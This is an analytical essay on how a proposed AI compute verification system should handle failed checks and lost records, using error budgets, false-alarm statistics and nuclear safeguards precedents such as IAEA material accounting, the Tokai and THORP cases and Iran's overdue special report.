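Microsoft's customers had no independent fingerprints to check the company's account against. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a design that would give a verifier such fingerprints for all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) also discusses what should happen when a check fails, and proposes an agreed rate for one type of fault. The paper is a working draft on which Cankaya invites corrections from experts, and the system is still being designed.

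### From capture to verdict

The design relies on network taps, the cable-mounted hashing devices that Cankaya and colleagues proposed. A customer's prompt reaches the tap mixed in with everything else on the line, such as file transfers and engineers' login sessions. Without separating the prompt from the other traffic, the tap divides it all into groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and hashes each group.

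Both the operator and the verifier receive each hash and note when it arrived. The operator also recomputes every hash from its own unencrypted copy of the traffic, mainly to confirm that the verifier's tap is sending nothing else. An honest operator would also learn from this check almost at once if its copy was incomplete. The operator then writes a manifest listing which stretches of hashes belong to each prompt, answer or file.

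When the verifier challenges a random selection of hashes, the operator feeds the data behind them into a sealed room inside the data center, along with the technical details needed to repeat the work. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have computers there that they trust. Each set of computers checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI model on the same input, compares the result with the recorded output and checks whether the agreement allowed the work. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers' results match, and it normally contains little more than the hashes they examined.

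The operator may regenerate some data instead of storing it. If it loses a model's answer but still has the prompt, the weights and the settings, it could repair the loss by running the model again to produce data that match the old hash. The network software would also have to divide the answer into packets exactly as before, and Cankaya notes that ordinary operating systems do not do this consistently. A lost prompt could not be recovered unless the customer had kept a copy.

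### What happens when a check fails

If the operator cannot produce the challenged data, or produces data that do not match the hash, it "has failed the challenge outright". If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, Cankaya calls for an investigation, because the operator may have misdescribed the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. An investigation also follows if the computers in the sealed room produce different results from each other.

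The most ordinary accidents, such as a dead disk or a single corrupted byte, therefore lead to the harshest result, an outright failure. Cankaya does not specify what happens after a failure, so it might lead to questions rather than penalties, but the rule has no exception for accidental loss.

The same disk fault could also have different consequences for the operator depending on which file it destroyed. To repeat a computation exactly, the computers in the sealed room need the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips were processing together. This changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log it. If a fault wipes an hour of that log, every prompt and answer still matches its hash, but some repeated runs come out slightly different, and the verifier presumably opens an investigation. If the fault wipes an hour of prompts instead, the operator fails outright.

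A broken tap sends no hashes, so there is nothing to challenge. Cankaya expects the verifier to notice the missing hashes, and suggests that the taps could sign running summaries of everything they have hashed, so that the verifier could detect any hash lost on the way. The taps are the verifier's equipment, so it would be unfair to count their failures against the operator automatically.

### The fault budget

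The budgeted fault rate protects the operator's secrets from the verifier, and does not cover any of these lost records. The sealed room handles model weights and customers' data, and only the verdict is supposed to leave. But a fault can also reveal information, because the verifier can see that no verdict came out. If the verifier's computer caused faults on purpose, each one could leak one bit (a single yes or no) about the secret data. So the two sides need to agree in advance on a rate for such faults, and a higher rate would cast suspicion on the verifier.

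Cankaya gives no figure and asks readers what leakage, if any, would be acceptable. Probably very little would be, since the paper warns that even a few bits leaking from the sealed room could matter. An honest operator's hardware might rarely use up the allowance. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found roughly one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation. A sealed room with 200 chips would run for about 1.75 million chip-hours a year, so even at the higher rate it would have such an error about once every 19 years. But defective chips make mistakes far more often, and software faults could easily outnumber both.

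When a repeated computation gives a very different result, Baker and colleagues recommend running it again. But each retry in the sealed room is another opportunity to leak a bit of information.

An agreement that adopted this design would need a separate budget for lost records. Its size would depend on how often honest operators lose data and how much a missing record could hide, not on how many bits a verifier might steal.

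### Attribution and plausible deniability

The strict rule on missing records is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion of attribution, or how to decide what caused an anomaly. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. Inspections deter much less if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. The paper's example of escalating on ambiguous evidence is the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An operator that fails outright because of one flipped bit is in a similar position.

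The design borrows its theory of deterrence from two cryptographers, Aumann and Lindell. A party will not cheat if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

This assumes that every anomaly leads to a finding of cheating. If only some do, the left side has to be multiplied by that share. Suppose a state gains 5 units by cheating and loses 10 if caught, and a violation has a 95% chance of producing an anomaly. If every anomaly leads to a finding, the expected loss is 9.5, which is more than the gain. If only 30% do, the expected loss is 2.85, and the state is better off cheating. More sampling would barely help, because detection is already close to certain.

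Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to show which false alarms are typical and where they come from. The two sides would also agree on a procedure that requires increasing levels of disclosure until it leads to a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves that procedure open, partly because it is a political question, and asks readers what experience with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could contribute.

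Readers of the copy of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* on the forum LessWrong pressed this point. One argued that deterrence works only if an alarm means cheating, and that the AI programs meant to judge whether work was permitted will raise false alarms. The same reader called attribution "still the least-specified part of the proposal" and objected to leaving it to politics, since the false-alarm rate is a measurable property of the detector and limits what any investigation can establish, whoever runs it. That seems right, and it applies to lost records too. Another reader said that giving the operator a say in the fault budget and the sampling rules "feels gameable", but could not yet show how.

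The discussion also identified software updates as a likely source of innocent mismatches. One reader warned that any update could slightly change a model's results, so repeated runs would no longer match. Cankaya replied that a model answering requests normally gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder to repeat. If an operator failed to record an update properly, that one error would cause many mismatches to begin at the same moment.

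### One lost record in 10,000

The paper's appendix gives the chance that random checks find at least one flawed record. If a share p of all records is flawed and the verifier checks n of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that an honest operator has lost one record in 10,000 and the verifier checks 10,000:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

An operator that has done nothing wrong but has lost 0.01% of its records therefore fails 63% of inspections. This 63% is the false-alarm probability, the chance that a test flags a compliant party. The 0.01% loss rate is an illustration.

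The number of checks is realistic for this design. *If you can't trust, then verify*, another writer's simplified account of the proposal, describes thousands of audits a day and uses 10,000 as an example. At that rate, the honest operator would fail a check on about 230 days a year and would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a week without a failure.

Better storage would help, but the standard is demanding. CERN's old corruption figures suggest a loss rate of about five records in a million. At that rate, 10,000 checks a day would still produce about 18 failures a year. To keep the chance of any failure in a year to 1%, the operator could lose no more than about three records in a billion. Keeping three copies and repairing them promptly might achieve that for independent disk failures, but it would not protect against a faulty script.

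The strict rule is even harsher because the taps divide traffic without regard to file boundaries. The verifier may have to challenge a long run of hashes to be sure of getting a complete file. If each challenge covers 100 hashes and the data for one hash in 10,000 has been lost, about 1% of challenges will fail. Anyone setting an error budget would have to specify whether it is measured in hashes, files or challenges.

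Demanding zero failures has a small statistical advantage. If 10,000 random checks all succeed, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the records are flawed. With one missing record in the sample, that limit rises to about 0.047%, and with three, to about 0.078%.

Suppose the verifier opens an inquiry only when it finds at least five missing records. The honest operator would trigger an inquiry in about 0.4% of inspections. An operator missing one record in 1,000 would trigger one in about 97%, compared with nearly 100% under the strict rule. Allowing up to four missing records therefore lowers detection by about three percentage points and almost eliminates false alarms.

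This works only if the loss rate stays fairly steady. If a bug like Microsoft's destroyed 1% of the records, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 missing ones, far above any sensible threshold. Because the verifier would know when each hash arrived, it could see that the missing records all came from the same few hours. That would suggest a single cause, though possibly a deliberate one.

### Reporting the losses first

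Cankaya's sequence of steps gives the operator no opportunity to report a loss before a challenge, but an agreement could easily add one. The operator would regularly check its stored data against the hashes and send the verifier a list of the hashes it could no longer match. The list would reveal no business secrets, because the verifier already holds every hash on it. If both sides logged all messages, they could prove whether the report or the challenge came first.

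Suppose that the operator holds 100 million records, has lost 10,000 of them and reports 9,900 before the verifier draws its sample. The verifier sets the reported records aside and samples from the rest. Only 100 unreported losses remain, about one in a million, so the chance that 10,000 checks hit one falls from 63% to 1%. Other levels of reporting give these results:

| Share of losses reported in advance | Chance that 10,000 checks find an unreported loss | Expected finds in a year of daily inspections |
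|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 365 |
| 50% | 39% | 183 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 37 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Even an operator that reported 99% of its losses should expect daily inspections to find three or four gaps a year, so discovered gaps would still need an allowance, though a much smaller one.

Reporting would also make each unreported gap stronger evidence of cheating. Without reporting, a randomly chosen record has a one in 10,000 chance of being missing even if the operator is honest. With 99% of losses reported, the chance of an unreported gap is one in a million. If a cheater stays silent about deliberate deletions, the likelihood ratio for a single unreported gap rises a hundredfold. However, nobody can check the contents of records reported lost, so the number of reported losses would need its own limit, and inspectors would need other evidence, such as power use, for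 the hours those records covered.

### Lost records in other proposals

Baker and colleagues treat faults mostly as measurement error, and in compute accounting that error can be far larger than the effect of lost records. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, based on an assumed chip efficiency. Suppose it assumes 60% of the theoretical maximum, but an honest operator achieves only 50%. The declared work would then account for only 83% of the chip-hours. The missing 17% is more than 1,600 times what losing one record in 10,000 would add, if each record covers a similar amount of work. To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that operators can reach in practice and giving technical help to those that fall short.

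Their list of responses to ambiguous findings does not single out missing records, but they propose using a reporting duty to decide who is to blame for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international verifier does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the party it reported. Otherwise, suspicion falls on the provider or government itself. A duty to report lost records would rest on the same reasoning.

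Baker and colleagues also suggest that customers could store their own data and submit it on request. This would help with confidentiality, but the records would then depend on many customers, whose backups would vary in quality. An agreement would have to specify whose error budget a customer's lost records would count against.

The executive summary of Scher and Thiergart's report does not mention lost records, but compute accounting implies that some loss is tolerable, because a violation requires many unexplained chip-hours. Over 60 days, a data center with 50,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours, and losing the records for one in 10,000 leaves 7,200 unexplained. A forbidden training run on 2,000 chips over the same period would use 2.88 million chip-hours, 400 times as many, so this much loss would hardly matter under a rule against large training runs.

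Cankaya's design is also meant to enforce finer rules, such as a ban on using a permitted model for fraud. A single record might be the evidence in such a case, so a stricter rule on missing records makes more sense. But the paper's standard is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential", which still leaves room for an allowance for missing records.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years. It outlines one scheme that combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data center with a separate, mutually verified data center that runs confidential checks. Records could go missing at either site or in transit, so the parties would have to decide who was responsible for a record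 at each stage.

*If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer in the sealed room could investigate a failed check, or that a team of people could come to look at the data. This is useful for a mismatch, where the data still exist. After a loss, the computer would have no data to check, and the team would have to examine disks and maintenance logs and question staff. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of past arms control, in which experts from both sides dealt with ambiguities as they arose. A similar body could see many small losses over the years and learn what an ordinary one looks like.

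## How nuclear safeguards set an allowance for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have used an agreed allowance for missing material since the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that nobody diverts their civilian uranium and plutonium to bombs. Some plants can never account for all their material, even when everyone is honest, so the IAEA needs a rule for how large a shortfall it will tolerate before investigating. This rule is the closest working precedent for an error budget in an AI agreement. Its main weakness is that the allowance at the largest plants is big enough to hide many bombs' worth of plutonium.

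### The material balance

About once a year, a plant measures all the nuclear material it holds and compares the result with its books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. A final measurement of 597 kg gives a MUF of 3 kg, while 602 kg gives a MUF of −2 kg, an apparent gain.

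The normal amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the kind of plant, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). Most reactors hold their fuel as separate items that inspectors can identify and count, so their MUF should be zero. Any other figure points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that someone should investigate.

Other plants handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. They include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Their staff weigh containers, estimate volumes in tanks and analyze samples, and each measurement has a small error. Some powder sticks to equipment, and some material leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore expects MUF at a bulk plant to differ from zero.

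### How large an error to expect

The IAEA publishes an expected uncertainty for each type of bulk plant. The figures are standard deviations, which measure how widely results scatter around their average, as a percentage of the material in the balance:

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
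| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Scrap storage | 4% |
| Waste storage | 25% |

The figure for waste is 125 times the figure for enrichment, so no single rate would have suited the whole industry. An AI agreement would probably also need different loss rates for different kinds of record.

The IAEA set these values in the 1970s, based on operating experience at each type of plant. It has never revised them, according to its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). They still serve as outer limits for a whole material balance, although they reflect what operators could achieve at the time.

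For individual measurements, such as weighing a container or analyzing a sample, the IAEA uses a separate set of target values, which it does update. A European association of safeguards researchers drew up the first list in 1979, and the IAEA issued its own in 1993. Inspectors measure some of the same items as the plant operator, and the IAEA has kept these paired results for more than 30 years. Its analysts use the differences within each pair to estimate the size of the errors. Experts from plants, laboratories and national authorities then agree on values that a typical plant laboratory should be able to reach under normal conditions. These values have no legal force.

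Revisions to the target values used to come about ten years apart. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes a new process in which a network of more than 100 experts can change a value whenever needed. An AI agreement would need a similar process from the start, because data centers replace their hardware and software much faster than reprocessing plants do.

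### When a shortfall triggers an inquiry

The IAEA combines the errors of all the measurements in a material balance into one standard deviation, σ (sigma), for material unaccounted for (MUF). It then tests whether the reported MUF is within two or three standard deviations of zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement error alone will put MUF outside the two-sigma limits about 4.6% of the time and outside the three-sigma limits about 0.3% of the time. The IAEA gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability, which corresponds to limits of about 2.6σ.

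Wider limits produce fewer false alarms but miss more real losses. Suppose σ is 2 kg and the alarm goes off at 6 kg. If someone removes 6 kg, measurement error is equally likely to push the reported MUF above or below the limit, so the test misses half of such thefts. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) shows that a loss must be at least 3.3σ to be detected 95% of the time with a false-alarm probability of 5%.

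In the 1970s, an expert group advising the IAEA recommended roughly this standard, with a detection probability of 90% to 95% and fewer than 5% false alarms. Critics disagree about the limit on false alarms. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms in order to catch more diversions, as airports did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that false alarms interrupt work, and that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch off the detectors. An AI agreement would face the same choice between catching more violations and limiting false alarms.

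The IAEA also adds up MUF over several periods, because losses that look normal each year may not look normal together. Suppose σ is 10 kg a year and a plant loses 10 kg every year for ten years. Each year's loss is only one standard deviation, so no single year stands out. The total loss is 100 kg, but σ for the total is only about 32 kg if the yearly errors are independent, because they partly cancel. The cumulative MUF is then just over three standard deviations. But if most of the error comes from a badly calibrated scale that nobody corrects, the same error recurs every year, σ for the total is about 100 kg, and the loss still looks normal.

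A state can exploit the allowance by removing material and letting the shortfall appear as ordinary MUF, a tactic the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". This works best where measurements are poor, because a larger σ allows a larger shortfall. To avoid rewarding careless operators, the IAEA also compares each plant's σ with the expected value in the table above, so a plant can attract attention for measuring badly even if its MUF is within the limits.

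A state could also keep MUF small by overstating how much plutonium it threw away as waste. The glossary calls such entries "MUF tuners" if inspectors have not verified them. A data center operator might similarly relabel missing records as files it was allowed to delete, so inspectors would have to check those deletions too.

### The problem of scale

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as 8 kg. With an uncertainty of 1%, the allowance quickly outgrows this amount as plants get larger:

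| Plutonium handled per year | Standard deviation | Three-sigma limit | Limit in significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 0.8 kg | 2.4 kg | 0.3 |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 24 kg | 3 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 240 kg | 30 |

The last row describes the design of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is meant to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who used to lead the IAEA's safeguards project there, made the same calculation in a 2009 report that Kuperman and colleagues quote. Johnson concluded that the IAEA also needed other measures, such as random inspections at short notice.

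If a state took 8 kg from such a plant over a year, the expected MUF would rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the IAEA had set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the theft would raise the probability of an alarm to about 6%. An alarm would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would make it almost worthless as evidence of cheating. At 1% uncertainty, a yearly balance could meet the 95% standard for a loss of 8 kg only if the plant handled no more than about 240 kg a year.

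Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out this problem in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller estimated that a loss at Rokkasho would have to reach 246 kg before a yearly balance could detect it with 95% confidence. By then the IAEA had accepted that it could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kg at large plants, and had adopted a weaker goal based on what its measurements could detect. It had dropped that goal from its criteria by 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw this as tightening the standards, but he suspects that it also hid how little the measurements could detect.

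The allowance fails at large plants because the IAEA based it on what honest operators can achieve, not on how much plutonium a bomb requires. This does not matter at a small plant, where normal error is well below 8 kg. A limit set as a percentage of chip-hours would fail in the same way in a large enough data center.

### Shorter periods, better tests, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year processes about 154 kg a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. If we ignore errors in measuring the stock inside the plant, a weekly balance could detect with 95% confidence a sudden loss of about 5 kg, which is below the 8 kg threshold.

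A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the material still in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Kuperman and colleagues report that one of the instruments used for this at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. More frequent tests also create more opportunities for false alarms, so the limits have to be wider. If the weekly errors were independent, an honest plant with a 1% false-alarm probability each week would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

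Frequent balances are also poor at detecting slow theft. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove about 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Bonner and colleagues cite work showing that a yearly test is more likely than monthly tests to detect theft spread out in the way that best avoids detection, although monthly tests are better at catching sudden losses. Before that work, some experts in the 1980s believed that monthly balances would detect more than yearly ones.

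Sequential tests try to catch both by combining evidence from many periods. One of them, Page's test, keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + MUF/σ − k)

The constant k is subtracted from the score each month, which pulls the score back toward zero when nothing is missing. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the score exceeds 4. If a plant reports a MUF of exactly one standard deviation every month, the score rises by 0.5 a month and the alarm goes off in the ninth month, although no single month's figure would be alarming on its own. A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k is better for sudden ones, so inspectors can run a test with each side by side.

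How much sequential testing helps depends on where the errors come from. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances in which a plant lost 0.3 standard deviations of material every month. When most of the error came from measuring a large stock inside the plant, testing each month separately detected the loss only 7% of the time, while a combination of two Page's tests detected it 74% of the time. An error in measuring the stock makes one month's balance too low and the next too high, and the sequential tests could largely correct for that. When the stock was smaller and errors that persisted from month to month mattered more, the combined test detected the loss only 10% of the time. Even the best possible test, which required knowing the pattern of loss in advance, detected it only 15% of the time.

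The other remedies do not depend on measuring the material. Inspectors put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the pools where used fuel waits for reprocessing. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) treats these as complements to accounting, which remains the fundamental safeguards measure. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all. In a data center, measurements of power use could similarly complement compute records.

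### Tokai and THORP

The best-known shortfall occurred at a plant in Tokai, Japan, which began making reactor fuel from plutonium in 1988. Powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the enclosures in which workers handled it. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the stuck powder without opening the equipment, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurements could not rule out the theft of enough to make a bomb.

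The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly, but the operator refused. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the dispute continued until a campaign group in Washington made the shortfall public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

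A similar discrepancy emerged after a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed. Its former operator had estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By 2009, workers dismantling the plant had collected 22 kg, and the French atomic energy commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. Nobody had stolen this plutonium, but the accounts had been wrong by more than the amount needed for a bomb.

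Tokai also has a reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that since 1977 this plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received in used fuel. A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. All three explanations are plausible, but plutonium in waste is hard to measure, and Lyman doubts that anyone could have known the figures so precisely. Inspectors who could not verify such a revision would have to take the operator's word for it, just as Microsoft's customers had to trust the company's explanation for its missing logs.

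The 2005 leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northwest England, was a real loss from the process rather than a measurement error, though the plutonium never left the building. A broken pipe to one of the plant's tanks for measuring incoming material spilled 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, according to the safety regulator's findings in World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Lyman's paper, written a few months after the leak, gives an estimate of 190 kg.

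The operator discovered the leak on April 20, 2005, at least eight months after it began, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The IAEA's goal for separated plutonium is to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month. The first warning came in March, when the plant's accounting staff noticed that the amount of material arriving differed from what they expected, and a camera inspection found the liquid in April. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that operators had failed to monitor instruments that could have alerted them earlier. A court later fined the company £500,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

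The leak eventually showed up in the plant's accounts, before the safety detectors, several of which were broken, picked it up. In 2001 the company and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational", but after the leak the company said its accounting system was not designed to follow material that closely. Lyman found no sign that the European inspectors had noticed the loss any sooner, although they had access to the plant's accounts.

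The fullest accounts of these cases come from critics who oppose building more such plants, and none of the cases involved proven theft. The figures still show that innocent shortfalls can exceed a bomb's worth of material and take years to resolve. At Tokai and Cadarache, resolving the shortfall required dismantling equipment. Inspectors often could not resolve the loss of a compute record in a similar way, because a destroyed record might leave nothing to find.

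### Where the comparison fails

MUF is mostly measurement error. The plutonium is usually still in the plant or its waste, but nobody can measure it accurately enough. Each lost record, by contrast, is a separate event, and commitments let the verifier count such losses exactly, however large the data center is.

In this respect, a data center with commitments is more like a reactor with fuel that inspectors can count than like a reprocessing plant. Unlike a reactor, which should never lose a fuel assembly, an honest data center will lose some records. The allowance would therefore have to be based on how often records are lost, with no extra margin for measurement error. The number of losses would still vary by chance from month to month, and clustered losses would make it vary much more than a bell curve predicts, so a three-sigma rule would be unsafe.

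Measurement errors can also go in both directions. Over many years, an honest bulk plant with well-calibrated instruments should report gains about as often as losses, so a long run of losses is suspicious. The number of missing records, however, can never be negative. An honest data center will report losses every year, so inspectors would have to compare them with the agreed rate instead of with zero.

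The nuclear method fits compute accounting better because the verifier's estimate of chip-hours is an uncertain measurement. An agreement could set limits for that estimate in the same way as for material unaccounted for (MUF), using paired measurements by operators and inspectors. It should keep a separate allowance for lost records, because the larger uncertainty about chip-hours could otherwise hide those losses.

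Nuclear accounts record known accidental losses separately from measurement error. If an operator knows that an accident has destroyed or dispersed material beyond recovery, it subtracts the amount from its books under a separate IAEA category, "other loss", so the amount does not appear in MUF. The state may also have to send the IAEA a special report. A lost compute record is closer to an "other loss" than to MUF.

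## IAEA special reports, and the one Iran has not sent

If a state suspects it has lost nuclear material, its safeguards agreement requires it to send the IAEA a special report without waiting for the next inventory. This requirement is the closest nuclear equivalent of a duty to report lost compute records. Iran has owed the IAEA such a report since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

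### Paragraph 68

The duty comes from paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for the IAEA's agreements with states without nuclear weapons. A state must report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. It must also report if the containment (the walls, tanks and containers that hold the material) has changed unexpectedly, enough that someone could have removed material without permission.

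Under this wording, suspicion of a loss is enough to require a report. A rule like this would arguably have required a report on the THORP leak as soon as the accounting staff noticed a discrepancy, before a camera found the liquid. The containment trigger goes further, because it can require a report even if no material is missing. In an AI data center, the equivalent might be an unplugged logging device, or a stolen password that lets someone delete stored records. The operator would have to report either one, even if every record later matched its hash.

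The state and the IAEA fix the loss limits in subsidiary arrangements, which are detailed and usually confidential supplements to the agreement. Each limit works like an error budget for a single incident. An accidental loss below the limit needs no special report, but it still goes into the accounts under the code LA. The plant's operating records must also describe what the staff did to find the cause and size of the loss.

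This last duty would suit compute records. An operator that lost fifty small batches of logs over five years would have fifty investigations on file. Inspectors could then check, for example, whether the operator replaced a disk controller it had blamed for six of the losses.

"Without delay" is not a number of hours or days. A state can therefore always argue that it is still collecting the facts.

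Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the duty usually works, because states' safeguards reports are normally confidential. Outsiders know about Iran's missing report mainly because the IAEA's board released the Director General's reports on the dispute. If a state promptly reported a small loss and satisfied the inspectors, the public might never learn of it.

### From the operator to the state

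A safeguards agreement binds a government, but plant workers are usually the first to notice a loss, so governments pass the reporting duty on to operators through domestic law. In the United States, *Special reports* (2018), section 75.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators under IAEA safeguards to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if a loss exceeds the limits in their license or if an unexpected change in containment makes unauthorized removal possible. These triggers closely follow paragraph 68.

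The same section sets a limit of zero for anyone covered by a separate safeguards agreement for US territories in the Caribbean, so they must report any loss. This is presumably practical because those territories have so little nuclear material. An AI agreement could likewise set a limit of zero for a few important records, such as the final checkpoint of a large training run, while allowing some loss among millions of routine log entries.

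Another US rule, 10 CFR 74.11, requires operators to notify the NRC within one hour of discovering a loss or theft of plutonium or enriched uranium. The deadline does not apply to inventory differences, the American term for MUF. A plant whose yearly count comes out 2 kg short does not have to telephone within the hour if the shortfall is within the expected measurement error, but it does if a worker finds that a container has disappeared, even one that held far less than 2 kg.

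An AI agreement could copy this distinction. A few missing records with no known cause would go into a monthly count, which inspectors would compare with the error budget. A fire, a faulty script or a broken logging service would require an immediate report, because somebody knows it happened.

Operators could abuse the distinction by describing a known incident as an unexplained discrepancy. If the deadline starts at discovery, they could also avoid it by not checking for losses. Storage systems usually generate error messages and repair tickets, and if the agreement required operators to keep these, inspectors could later work out when the staff first knew of a loss.

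Reporting through a government adds a second delay, since officials may hold back a report that embarrasses them. An operator could avoid this delay by notifying the verifier and its own government at the same time. Governments might want to check the report for secrets first, but they would find little to remove if it listed only the missing hashes.

### Deadlines and the time a diversion needs

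Although paragraph 68 sets no deadline, the IAEA has targets for how quickly its own inspections should detect a diversion. It calls them timeliness goals, and it bases them on roughly how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these estimates:

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
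| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

The goals are not strict enough to guarantee a warning in time. A state that already has highly enriched uranium in metal form might need only seven to ten days to make weapon parts, so it could finish them before the next monthly inspection. A special report has to arrive well within the month to be much use.

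A similar calculation would give very different deadlines for different data centers. The earlier example of a forbidden training run used 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours. If the work divided perfectly among more chips,

days needed = 2,880,000 ÷ (number of chips × 24)

A data center with 10,000 chips would need 12 days and one with 50,000 chips would need 2.4 days. If sites had 30 days to report lost records, inspectors would still have 30 days to check the smallest site before its 60-day run ended, but the largest could finish its run about four weeks before its report was due. Real training jobs don't divide perfectly across chips, so the runs would take longer than this, but the deadline should still depend on the size of the data center. It would also have to be shorter if better methods reduced the computing power that a dangerous model requires.

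### The attacks and the request for a report

Iran's relations with the IAEA were poor before the attacks of June 2025. On June 12 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13. Israel began its attacks that morning, so the IAEA cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

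The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%, fairly close to the 90% typical of weapons. At 60%, that stock contained about 265 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock was enough for about ten bombs.

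The 60% uranium is also easy to move. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, estimates that it would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 cm across. Rauf, who used to head the IAEA's verification and security policy office, writes that as the strikes began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Iran promised to explain these measures later. It may therefore have moved some of the uranium before the buildings were bombed.

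In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement. He proposed several steps, including a special report on Iran's highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. On July 30 the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month timeliness goal and told it that verification of the highly enriched uranium was overdue.

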